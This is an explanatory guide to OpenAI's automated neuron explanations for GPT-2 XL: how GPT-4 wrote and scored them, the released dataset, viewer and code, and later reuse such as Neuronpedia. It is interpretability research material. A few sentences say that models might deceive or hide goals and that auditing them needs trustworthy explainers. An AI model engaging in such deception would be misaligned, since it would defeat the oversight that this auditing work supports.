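# OpenAI's public neuron explanations for GPT-2 XL: the dataset, the viewer and the code

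## What OpenAI released in May 2023

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI released the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), along with a set of neuron descriptions, a website for browsing them and code for making more. The ten researchers, all at OpenAI, had used GPT-4 to describe in a few words of English what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had published in 2019, is a much smaller language model with 307,200 neurons.

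### Neurons and activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Each has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's numbers separately.

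The neurons in the paper are the hidden units of the model's feed-forward parts. Each of the 48 layers has 6,400 of them, for a total of 307,200. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to it (GELU in GPT-2) and outputs a single number, its activation. It does this at every token, so a text of 64 tokens yields 64 activations per neuron and nearly 20 million for the whole model.

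Anyone who has the model can record every neuron's activations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens the result to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but notes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." To explain a neuron, researchers traditionally collected the texts on which it was most active and looked for what they had in common. If the highest activations fall on "ran", "walked", "kicked" and "tiptoed", the neuron probably has something to do with moving one's feet.

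This works reasonably well for a handful of neurons. But at five minutes each, one person would need about 25,600 hours to get through GPT-2 XL, or more than twelve years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL is also a small model, and OpenAI's main stated reason for automating the job was that manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The company wanted to look inside models because their outputs might not reveal whether they rely on biased rules of thumb or engage in deception. It also had a wider plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and it expected explanations to improve as the models writing them improved.

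### Three roles and one score

The method gives three jobs to language models. GPT-2 XL is the subject model, the one under study. The researchers ran it on a large sample of 64-token excerpts from its own training data and recorded every neuron's activations. (Descriptions of the paper disagree on the size of the sample. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 excerpts, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give 50,000.)

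For each neuron, GPT-4 was the explainer model. It received five excerpts with very high activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 was also the simulator model, which received the phrase and a text without activations and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

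The simulator is the clever part of the design because it turns each explanation into predictions, which can be checked for errors. There were 307,200 explanations, too many for people to do this by hand. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, shows a real example, a neuron in the fifth layer with the explanation "citations". The neuron activates on a reference to a verse of the Testament of Moses.

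A toy text of six tokens shows how the score behaves. Suppose that a neuron's explanation is "names of cities".

| | They | visited | Paris | and | then | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction with a false alarm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is calculated after subtracting each row's mean from its entries. It is the sum of the two rows' token-by-token products, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. For the first prediction this is 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3), or 0.97. For the second, which wrongly puts a 10 on "They", it is 46.7 / √(51.3 × 133.3), or 0.56.

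A perfect match would score 1, so missing the weak activation on "Texas" lowers the score by only 0.03, while one confident false alarm lowers it by a further 0.41. Correlation measures whether two rows rise and fall together, regardless of their scale, so a prediction of 5 on "Paris" instead of 10 would also score 0.97.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score in the release comes from ten text excerpts, five containing top activations and five chosen at random. Most neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts alone might contain almost no activations to predict. Because half the excerpts show the neuron's most extreme behaviour, a high score is good evidence about that behaviour but weaker evidence about lower activations.

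A high correlation also does not show that the neuron does anything with the concept in the explanation. To test this, the team tried ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They divided this by the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation, and subtracted the ratio from 1. A score of 1 means that the predictions can replace the neuron's activations without changing the output, and 0 means that they do no better than its average activation. The team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy that took far less compute. It also checked that human judges preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case GPT-4's explanations contained phrases that helped it predict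 activations but meant nothing to a reader.

### The dataset, the viewer and the code

OpenAI released three things:

- A dataset, with GPT-4's explanation and score for each of the 307,200 neurons, the predictions behind the score and a sample of the neuron's real activations. It also lists related tokens and neurons, and some neurons that the researchers found interesting. It is for people who want to search or compute over many neurons without paying to explain them again.
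- The neuron viewer, a website that shows one neuron's explanation and score next to texts on which it activates. It is for checking by eye whether an explanation fits.
- The code that writes and scores explanations, which calls publicly available models through OpenAI's paid interface. It is for explaining other neurons, or for testing a change to the method. Lee and colleagues used it in the second way, keeping the worked examples in the explainer's prompt and changing how the prompt presents the activations.

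OpenAI's announcement calls the subject model "GPT-2", but GPT-2 came in several sizes, and the figure of 307,200 neurons is for the XL version. OpenAI later added a dataset for GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the family, which made the models easier to confuse. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a catalogue entry that summarises the project's documentation, warns that results for the two models are hard to compare because OpenAI used a different method for GPT-2 Small. It also mentions a bug in OpenAI's version of GELU that made the activations differ slightly from those of the original GPT-2 code.

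According to the paper, Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with the simulation and scoring. Steven Bills built the pipeline that finds each neuron's top activations, built the explanation and scoring pipeline with Saunders, and made the open-source version of the code. Cammarata and Saunders built the neuron viewer, with smaller contributions from Bills, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu. Mossing worked out the connection weights between neurons and ran the comparisons with simpler, token-based explanations.

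### How well the explanations scored

OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly." *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the activation data, reports a mean score of about 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. The explanation shown for a random neuron in the viewer is therefore likely to predict little of that neuron's activity.

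OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. In its view, a score that high means the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when most active. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. The two figures are compatible, because "over 1,000" is only a minimum. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons score between 0.83 and 0.98, so there must be more than 1,000 above 0.8. They also found that most of these 1,000 are in the first few layers, so filtering the dataset for high scores gives a sample weighted heavily towards the start of the network.

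The sample will also be rather dull. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones. The researchers found some interesting neurons by other means. Pichat and colleagues list several from the paper: a neuron that activates on "had" only in hypothetical contexts, another that activates on "together" only after "get", and another that activates when a sequence breaks its own pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. These neurons are interesting because the token alone does not determine their activation. Mossing found many such neurons by looking for ones whose activations differ from a simple lookup table of each token's average activation.

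The scores are low partly because of GPT-4's explanations, which were worse than those of human contractors and tended to be too broad, naming a general category when the neuron responded to something narrower. Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable explainer, or had GPT-4 propose counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. But Pichat and colleagues report that the human explanations also scored low, which suggests that many neurons have no short description.

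One of the team's own experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers searched layer 10 for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well, alternating between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the directions, against 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, since the search optimised the same score that the researchers reported. Still, it is hard to see how the gap could be so wide if single neurons were the natural thing to explain.

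Explanations scored worse for larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This is discouraging because the method is meant to handle large models.

### What OpenAI warned about and what it hoped for

OpenAI listed four limitations in its announcement. The first is that the explanations are short phrases, which cannot capture a neuron with complicated behaviour. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and others might track a single concept for which people have no word.

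An explanation describes only the text that activates a neuron, not what the activation then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would get the same score either way.

The method also doesn't explain the mechanism that produces the activations. An explanation describes a correlation in one body of text, and even a high-scoring one could fail badly on another kind of text. This is probably the most serious of the four limitations for users of the dataset, because they can't tell from the score when an explanation will fail. The last limitation is that the whole procedure takes a lot of computing.

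In this work, a stronger model explained a weaker one. Auditing the strongest models for hidden goals may mean relying on an explainer that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy. The paper also raises this difficulty, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* noted it at the time. The researchers hoped that smaller, trustworthy models might do the explaining, or that the attempt would at least teach them enough to design better audits.

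OpenAI said that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models, before and after deployment, to detect safety problems, but that its techniques were still far from able to reveal behaviour such as dishonesty. It asked other researchers to develop techniques that produce higher-scoring explanations and to build better tools for exploring GPT-2 with the existing explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of language models, now offers a modified version of OpenAI's explainer on its *oai_token-act-pair* page. This version has been used with newer models such as GPT-4o to explain parts of Google's Gemma 2B.

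## Finding and reading the data on one neuron

Each neuron in the dataset has a layer number, from 0 to 47, and a position within that layer, from 0 to 6,399, which together identify it. OpenAI put the data in public storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in five groups of files, each with one file per neuron. SourcePulse warns that access may require Azure credentials, but at least one modified version of OpenAI's code loads neurons without an Azure account.

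| Folder | What each file contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| collated-activations | Text excerpts with the neuron's activation at every token, and basic statistics | What text does the neuron respond to, and how strongly? |
| explanations | GPT-4's explanation, its score and the simulated activations | What did GPT-4 make of the neuron, and where were its predictions wrong? |
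| related-neurons/weight-based | The earlier and later neurons with the strongest positive and negative connections | Which neurons drive this one, and which does it drive? |
| related-tokens/activation-based | The tokens with the highest average activation | Which tokens activate the neuron in most contexts? |
| related-tokens/weight-based | The tokens with the most positive and negative input and output weights | Which tokens should activate the neuron, and which next tokens does it make more likely? |

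Someone with no particular neuron in mind can start from OpenAI's lists of interesting ones, which come with preliminary descriptions.

### Activations and explanations

The activation file is the best place to start, because GPT-4's explanation is based on only a small part of it. The file has three kinds of sample. The top excerpts show where the neuron activates most strongly. Random excerpts from several quantiles (bands of the range from weak to strong activation) show whether the same pattern continues at lower levels. A completely random sample shows how the neuron behaves on ordinary text.

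OpenAI chose the top excerpts by their single most active token, as Lee and colleagues explain. An excerpt with one sharp spike therefore outranks one with fairly high activations throughout, and most of a top excerpt may have nothing to do with the neuron. The token with the spike and the words before it are the relevant part, because GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right and nothing after the spike can have contributed to it.

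The explanation file contains everything needed to check a score: the ten scoring excerpts (the top five come first), the real activations and GPT-4's predictions. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recalculated the scores of 400 neurons from these files and matched the published figure every time, apart from rounding error. The score is a single correlation over all the tokens in the ten excerpts, about 640 in total, not an average of ten correlations. Anyone can repeat the calculation without paying for a model, and can find the tokens where the predictions failed.

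### What the weights add

The activation files depend on the texts that OpenAI happened to run through the model. The weight-based files come from GPT-2 XL's parameters alone.

As GPT-2 XL processes a text, it keeps a running list of 1,600 numbers for each token. Before each feed-forward part, layer normalisation rescales the list and multiplies each number by a learned constant, the gain. Every neuron has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights. The model multiplies each normalised number by the matching input weight and adds up the results, then computes the neuron's activation from that sum. It multiplies the output weights by the activation and adds them to the running list. Neurons in later layers take their input from the same list, so an early neuron can affect a later one directly.

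OpenAI defines the strength of the connection from neuron *a* to neuron *b* in a later layer as the output weights of *a*, times the gain in *b*'s layer, times the input weights of *b*:

strength(*a* → *b*) = Σᵢ outᵢ(*a*) × gᵢ × inᵢ(*b*)

The sum runs over the 1,600 positions in the list. If there were only three positions, with output weights (2, −1, 0), gains (1, 2, 1) and input weights (3, 1, 5), the strength would be 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. Activity in *a* pushes *b* up if the strength is positive and down if it is negative. The related-neurons files list the most positive and most negative connections. Interpreting their format takes some guesswork, because OpenAI's repository doesn't include the definition of the data structure.

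The formulas for tokens use a token's embedding in place of one of the neurons. The embedding, *e*, is the list of 1,600 numbers that represents the token when it enters the model.

input weight(*t* → *a*) = Σᵢ eᵢ(*t*) × gᵢ × inᵢ(*a*)

output weight(*a* → *t*) = Σᵢ outᵢ(*a*) × fᵢ × eᵢ(*t*)

Here *f* is the gain of the last layer normalisation, which the model applies just before calculating its next-token probabilities. A large positive output weight means that the neuron, when active, directly raises the chance of token *t* coming next.

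This helps answer the question that Bills and colleagues left open about a neuron that activates on full stops. If its highest output weights are for capitalised words, it is probably preparing the model to start a new sentence. If the top tokens are unrelated, it may be counting sentences or doing something else.

The formulas describe only the direct path. They omit a neuron's effects through the attention parts and other neurons in between, and they omit layer normalisation, which divides the list by an amount that varies with the text. Input tokens should be most informative in early layers, where the list still resembles the token's embedding, and output tokens in late layers, where little processing remains.

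### An example: layer 5, neuron 131

For the "citations" neuron, which is in the sixth layer (layer 5, because the numbering starts at 0), the viewer displays the explanation with two copies of an excerpt. One copy is highlighted with the neuron's real activations and the other with GPT-4's simulated ones. In the excerpt, Moses receives instructions to anoint some books with cedar and store them in earthenware jars, followed by a reference in brackets to Testament of Moses 1:16–17.

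If the explanation is right, the neuron's activations should be low on the story and high on the reference. The real activations fit this pattern. The simulated ones do too, since the explanation given to the simulator is just the word "citations", and the reference is the obvious place to predict high values.

But the excerpt would fit several other explanations equally well. The neuron could respond to chapter-and-verse numbers in particular, to anything in brackets after a quotation, or to the names of religious texts. GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, so the narrower possibilities are worth checking. If the other top excerpts include academic references with an author and a year, the neuron isn't specific to scripture. The quantile samples can show whether weaker activations also fall on citations, and the output weights can show whether the neuron promotes digits, closing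 brackets or something else.

The viewer and the files contain activations only for OpenAI's own excerpts. Seeing how the neuron responds to a new sentence, such as one with an invented citation, requires running GPT-2 XL.

### Errors in the data and access in 2026

Anyone who runs GPT-2 XL with the original code can expect small differences from the stored activations because of the GELU bug that SourcePulse mentions, not because of a mistake of their own. The bug doesn't affect recalculating a published score, which compares GPT-4's predictions with the stored activations. It matters more for very weak activations, where a small shift is a large part of the value.

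Readers can also easily open the wrong model's data. GPT-2 Small also has a layer 5, neuron 131, and its record looks equally plausible. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so a layer or neuron number outside that range must refer to GPT-2 XL. If both numbers are within the range, the reference is ambiguous unless the author names the model. The mix-up matters because the two models' scores aren't comparable.

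The files were probably still available in 2026. Chen used 400 neurons from the release in a study dated 30 October 2026, but didn't give a download date. Bills and colleagues' paper was online in the same storage location as the files in June. The viewer may no longer work, but a short script can reproduce its main display because the explanation file has the text, the explanation and both sets of activations.

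### Using the data without the explanations

In *Neuropsychology of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) used average activations instead of GPT-4's explanations. For each of the 12,800 neurons in layers 0 and 1, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They thought that OpenAI's reliance on the most extreme excerpts was too restrictive, and that GPT-4 might have described only a small subcategory of what each neuron responds to.

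Pichat and colleagues ranked each neuron's 100 tokens by average activation and measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and that of the next token on the list. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. Pairs with the same activation to two decimal places were no more alike, at 0.375 and 0.406. Pichat and colleagues concluded that two tokens can activate a neuron equally without being close in meaning. For example, the list for neuron 113 in layer 1 includes "whiskey", "tobacco", "caramel" and "vanilla" as well as "Denmark", "Croatia" and "Switzerland".

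That example is more convincing than the averages. The researchers called 0.38 low because it is below 0.5, and didn't compare it with the similarity of randomly paired tokens. When they repeated the measurement with three other embedding models, the averages were between 0.53 and 0.59. They trusted GPT-2 XL's embeddings more, partly because the tokens come from its own vocabulary. Comparing neighbours on a ranked list also can't distinguish a neuron with two coherent meanings, such as indulgences and European countries, from one with no pattern, because both would produce many dissimilar pairs.

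Averaging also loses the context, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The neuron that activates on "had" only in hypothetical sentences might output 8 there and 0 elsewhere. If one "had" in ten is hypothetical, its average for "had" is 0.8, and a token on which it always outputs 1 would rank higher. The neuron that detects a break in a sequence may have no token with a high average. Losing the context probably matters less in layers 0 and 1, where neurons respond more to individual words, but for the same reason the results may not hold in the other 46 layers.

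In a follow-up published a month later, Pichat and colleagues report that the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly are closer in meaning than those that activate it less. If this holds generally, the top excerpts make a neuron look more consistent than it is, and the quantile samples are the place to look for the rest of its behaviour.

### Neuronpedia, from guessing game to research site

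To improve the explanations, Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia in July 2023 as a game in which members of the public explained neurons. He started from OpenAI's data and tools and from Neuroscope, the researcher Neel Nanda's collection of the text excerpts that activate neurons most strongly. William Saunders, who had devised OpenAI's scoring method, had informally advised Lin on what might be useful to safety researchers.

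Players looked at texts that activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, and a model scored each new explanation. Lin personally paid about $0.24 for each score, so players could submit only three new explanations a day at first, and later ten. At that price, scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $74,000, which gives some idea of what users of OpenAI's dataset save.

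The players' comments are useful to anyone browsing the neurons. For one player's neuron, the automatic explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings" didn't fit the texts at all. Another player suggested that the same neuron responded to grammar, perhaps to words on or after articles and possessives. A third thought that many neurons responded to exact keywords or turns of phrase, but that their automatic explanations were vague topics. Several worried that seeing other people's answers first would bias their own. Reading the explanation first in OpenAI's viewer could easily have the same effect, so it makes sense to study the real activations before reading it.

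Neurons with several meanings caused the most trouble. One player proposed separating the meanings with a vertical bar, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Lin replied that joining them with "or" should already work, because the score would reflect both. But an explanation with four or five parts would be unwieldy, and a separate explanation for each meaning would miss the activations for the others. Another user considered the problem almost impossible to solve and asked for a button to mark such neurons as a mess.

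Some users objected to explaining single neurons. Two neurons may activate on similar tokens and still do different jobs, depending on what they read from the model's running list of numbers (the residual stream) and what they add to it. OpenAI's weight files only partly address this. Other users recommended sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to break a model's activations into a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions, called features, often have a clearer meaning than neurons. Neuronpedia later dropped its game and became a research site for SAE features.

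Neuronpedia has kept some pages on individual neurons. In 2026, it had two explanations for neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, both produced with its version of OpenAI's explainer. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation was "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5's combined two unrelated things, mentions of a particular NBA player and runs of repeated numerals or symbols. Neither explanation had a score, so a visitor would have to check the activations to choose between them.

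## Writing and scoring explanations with the released code

OpenAI's code can write a new explanation for a neuron or score one that a person has written, so it can be used on neurons that have no score, such as the one on Neuronpedia with two competing explanations. For each text, the code takes a list of tokens and a list of the activations at those tokens. Both lists come from the activation file for a GPT-2 XL neuron, but the user has to supply them for anything else.

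### Writing the explanation

The code puts the neuron's five top excerpts into a prompt for the explainer model. Each line of an excerpt contains one token, a tab and the token's activation. The code first converts the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the highest activation in the five excerpts is 8, it becomes 10, and an activation of 4 becomes 5. Negative activations become 0. The prompt therefore shows the pattern of the neuron's activity but not its absolute strength.

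The prompt has instructions and a few worked examples before the excerpts. The examples are other neurons with their explanations. The model is instructed to describe what activates the neuron in a single sentence, without listing example words. The prompt ends with "this neuron activates for", and the model completes the sentence.

The whole prompt has to fit into the explainer's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The default setting allows 4,097 tokens, and the code shortens the worked examples if the prompt is too long. The alternative setting, for older models, allows 2,049 tokens and leaves room for only two of the neuron's excerpts. Explanations written under the two settings aren't really comparable.

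The default settings also include some randomness, so a second run can produce a different explanation. The difference can be large. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which explains neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows five candidate explanations for one neuron, with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The best describes word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Another, which scored 0.08, is about stability and reliability.

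It therefore makes sense to generate several explanations and keep the one with the highest score. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra attempts. The chosen explanation's score will be slightly too high, because it was selected partly for fitting the excerpts used for scoring, so a fair score requires new excerpts. In Choi and colleagues' test, with 25 candidates per neuron, the scores on the original and new excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average.

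### Simulating the activations

For each token in the ten scoring excerpts, which were not given to the explainer, the simulator assigns a probability to each possible activation, a whole number from 0 to 10. The code then multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results to get the expected value, which it uses as the predicted activation.

Suppose that at the token "Paris" the simulator gives a probability of 0.5 to "0", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to tokens that aren't numbers. The code discards the tokens that aren't numbers and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, so "0" has 0.625 and "8" has 0.375. The prediction is 8 × 0.375 = 3.

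The most likely single number here is 0, so a simulator that output only its most likely number would miss "Paris" entirely. The expected value also takes into account the probability the simulator gives to higher numbers. If the predictions at the other tokens are close to 0, a 3 stands out.

The straightforward way to get these probabilities is to send one request per token. This takes 640 requests per explanation, each repeating the instructions and worked examples. OpenAI's shortcut, the all-at-once method, needs only one request per excerpt.

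The code relies on a language model calculating probabilities for the next token at every position in its prompt, even where the next token is already there. It writes out the whole excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, then requests the 15 most likely tokens at each position in the prompt, without generating any new text. The tokens returned for the position just before each "unknown" show which numbers the model might have predicted instead.

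In the worked examples, the activations start as "unknown" and switch to real numbers partway through, so that a number is plausible on any line. Otherwise, after dozens of lines ending in "unknown", a model could predict only more of the same. The code discards any probability left on "unknown" when it rescales the probabilities.

### Calculating the score

The score is the pooled correlation between the predictions and the real activations. It doesn't matter that the predictions run from 0 to 10 while the activations are in the neuron's own units. If *a* stands for the activations and *p* for the predictions, multiplying every prediction by a positive number α and adding a constant β gives

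r(a, αp + β) = Σ(a − ā) α(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × α² Σ(p − p̄)²) = r(a, p)

Subtracting the mean removes β, and α cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. OpenAI's method includes a calibration step that converts the predictions into the neuron's units using a fitted straight line. As Chen points out, this step can't change the score as long as the line slopes upwards. A nonlinear conversion can change the score, such as squaring every prediction, which would exaggerate the high ones.

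The code also has fields for two other measures, R² and a score based on the average size of the errors. Both depend on the scale of the predictions, so they make sense only when the predictions are calibrated.

If the simulator predicts 0 everywhere, the correlation is undefined and the neuron gets no score. Anyone averaging scores over many neurons has to decide how to handle these cases. Leaving them out will usually make the explanations look better than they are, because the omitted explanations didn't help the simulator predict when the neuron activates.

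### What stops a run

In 2023, people outside OpenAI could use GPT-4 to write explanations but not as the simulator, because its public interface didn't return token probabilities. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator instead. The all-at-once method needs probabilities for tokens in the prompt, so an interface that returns them only for newly generated text supports only the slow, token-by-token method.

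One forum user reported that the demonstration notebooks didn't work and that six issues had been open on the project's page since May. The same user wanted to run a text through a model and measure its activations, but found only stored activations on Azure, without the code that had extracted them. The report about the notebooks is one person's experience and may be out of date. Anyone who wants to explain a different model will have to write the extraction code themselves.

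The fork (modified copy) that loads neurons without an Azure account also includes three of the shorter prompts that Lee and colleagues tested. Its notebooks have the simulation step switched off to save money, so they write explanations but don't score them until the user switches that step back on.

### Choosing a simulator

The easiest solution today is probably a model with public weights, since a user who runs the model can read all its probabilities. Chen tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. The test used the all-at-once method on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's original explanations and excerpts. Llama scored 0.125 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 182 neurons.

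Using a different model family may require changing the code, because the part that reads the all-at-once response checks for the way OpenAI's models split certain markers into tokens. According to a comment in the code, this check still needs to be generalised.

Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. It scored 0.197, higher than GPT-4. Most of its lead came from telling active excerpts from inactive ones, so the score doesn't show that Jev is better at judging individual tokens. Its developer hasn't disclosed its training data, so Jev might have seen OpenAI's dataset.

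Chen tested Jev by shuffling the explanations so that neurons had the wrong ones, and Jev's score fell to 0.017. This check is worth running on any new simulator, because one that scored nearly as well with the wrong explanations would be basing its predictions on something else.

The released code also has a simulator that needs no probabilities and should work with any chat model. The model repeats the excerpt with a number from 0 to 10 after each token. This method loses the advantage of expected values. If the model changes even one token while copying, the code replaces all its predictions for that excerpt with 0, without an obvious error. A copying mistake can therefore lower an explanation's score, so users should check for excerpts whose predictions are all 0 before concluding that the explanation is poor.

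Scores from different simulators aren't comparable. Choi and colleagues scored the same explanations of 100 neurons with two simulators. The average score was 0.61 with a small model they had trained for the task, and 0.38 with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's prompting method. That gap is much larger than most improvements researchers report from better explanations.

Simulation can also account for most of the cost. Lee and colleagues paid about $2.50 to explain 1,000 neurons in five ways with GPT-3.5, and $80 to simulate and score the results. When they used GPT-4 to write the explanations, the explanations alone cost $200.

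### Testing the explainer's prompt

Putting every token on its own line with a number takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, and makes it hard for a person to read. Lee and colleagues suspected that it was hard for models too. In October 2023 they published the main test of OpenAI's prompt, comparing it with four shorter formats:

- "Summary" shows the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations (the top 10%).
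- "Highlight" shows the text with square brackets around those tokens.
- "Highlight Summary" has both the brackets and the list.
- The fourth format, AVHS, is a variation on Highlight Summary that adds the activation values of the highlighted tokens.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
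| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The scores are averages for randomly chosen neurons, 20 from each layer for GPT-3.5 and 10 from each layer for GPT-4. Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which format had produced which explanation.

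When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, every shorter format scored higher than the original, and Summary scored highest. The formats did not differ significantly when GPT-4 wrote them. GPT-3.5 with the Summary format scored about as well as GPT-4 with any format, at a small fraction of the price, but the human judges slightly preferred GPT-4's explanations.

Lee and colleagues also used OpenAI's "neuron puzzles", 19 invented activation patterns with known correct explanations. With both explainers, the Summary format produced explanations closer to the correct ones than the original format did, but 19 puzzles are too few to support a firm conclusion.

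In one comparison, limited to neurons with a published score above 0.35, GPT-4 averaged slightly higher with the original format (0.228) than with Summary (0.225). This selection favours the original format, because the published scores also came from GPT-4 using that format. It picks neurons that GPT-4 had already explained well with the original format and leaves out any that only Summary could explain.

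Suppose two equally good prompts each explain 50 out of 100 neurons well, and 25 of these neurons are the same. On the 50 neurons that the first prompt explains well, it succeeds 50 times and the second prompt succeeds 25 times. The first looks twice as good only because of how the neurons were chosen. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the original format's small lead disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

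The bias makes the GPT-3.5 results more convincing, since Summary scored higher there (0.293 against 0.242) even though the neurons were selected in a way that favoured the original format. Filtering OpenAI's dataset for high scores and then testing a new method on the remaining neurons introduces the same bias. Drawing neurons at random from every layer avoids it.

Choi and colleagues later found that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, also wrote better explanations from highlighted text than from OpenAI's pairs. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the scores, as did including more worked examples. The format may not matter much for a strong explainer, but Summary is less than half as long as the original, so there is little reason to prefer the original except to reproduce OpenAI's results.

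### Projects that reuse the code

The code works for anything that has one activation per token, including SAE features, because it needs only tokens and numbers. Neuronpedia's explainer is a direct fork of OpenAI's code, and its standard version keeps OpenAI's default prompt. Neuronpedia shows results from OpenAI's newer models as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

These explainers don't always agree. For one feature of Gemma 2B, GPT-4o mini's explanation was about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4o's was "names of places or locations". The text shown beside them is a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which doesn't obviously fit either explanation.

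The fork's later prompts differ from OpenAI's. A version from May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also shows the explainer which next tokens the feature makes most likely, and tells it to leave out padding such as "phrases related to". The list of tokens gives the explainer some information about the feature's effects, which OpenAI's method did not provide. Another version, *np_acts-logits-general*, shows only the 24 tokens around the highest activation and has fewer instructions and examples, on the theory that newer models need less guidance.

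Neuronpedia built its early scorer as a thin wrapper around OpenAI's demonstration. In the test example, the explanation "fast animals" scores 0.89 on two short texts about a fox and a leopard. The instructions name GPT-4 as the simulator in one place and the older text-davinci-003 in another. Text-davinci-003 is more plausible because GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities.

The wrapper used the 20 texts with the highest activations and no random ones, which affected the scores. One neuron in GPT-2 Small activates on "she", but only as part of the word "shelled". Neuronpedia acknowledges that the automatic explanation, "female pronouns and related phrases", still got the top score, ahead of a much better one by a player. Texts chosen for high activations contain many uses of "shelled" and perhaps no ordinary use of "she", so they don't expose the mistake, whereas random texts might.

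EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, reused less of OpenAI's code. Its 2024 library for explaining SAE features, *sae-auto-interp*, has its own code for collecting activations and writing explanations, and uses a fork of OpenAI's code only for simulation. At that point the fork lacked the all-at-once shortcut, so simulation was computationally intensive. EleutherAI also developed tests that need less computation. One, called detection, asks a model whether a whole excerpt contains the feature, so it doesn't need a prediction for every token. According to Chen, Neuronpedia now runs a fork of EleutherAI's library for some of its scoring, so the code that writes an explanation and the code that scores it can come from different projects.

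### Projects that reuse only the method

Other researchers used the procedure but wrote their own software, or at least didn't rely on OpenAI's for the main work. A 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, was one of the first to apply the procedure to SAE features. Chen describes the paper as adopting OpenAI's loop of explaining and simulating, and Choi and colleagues report that it used the same kind of prompted simulator, but neither says whether the paper used OpenAI's code. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Anthropic later took a similar approach to SAE features of its Claude models.

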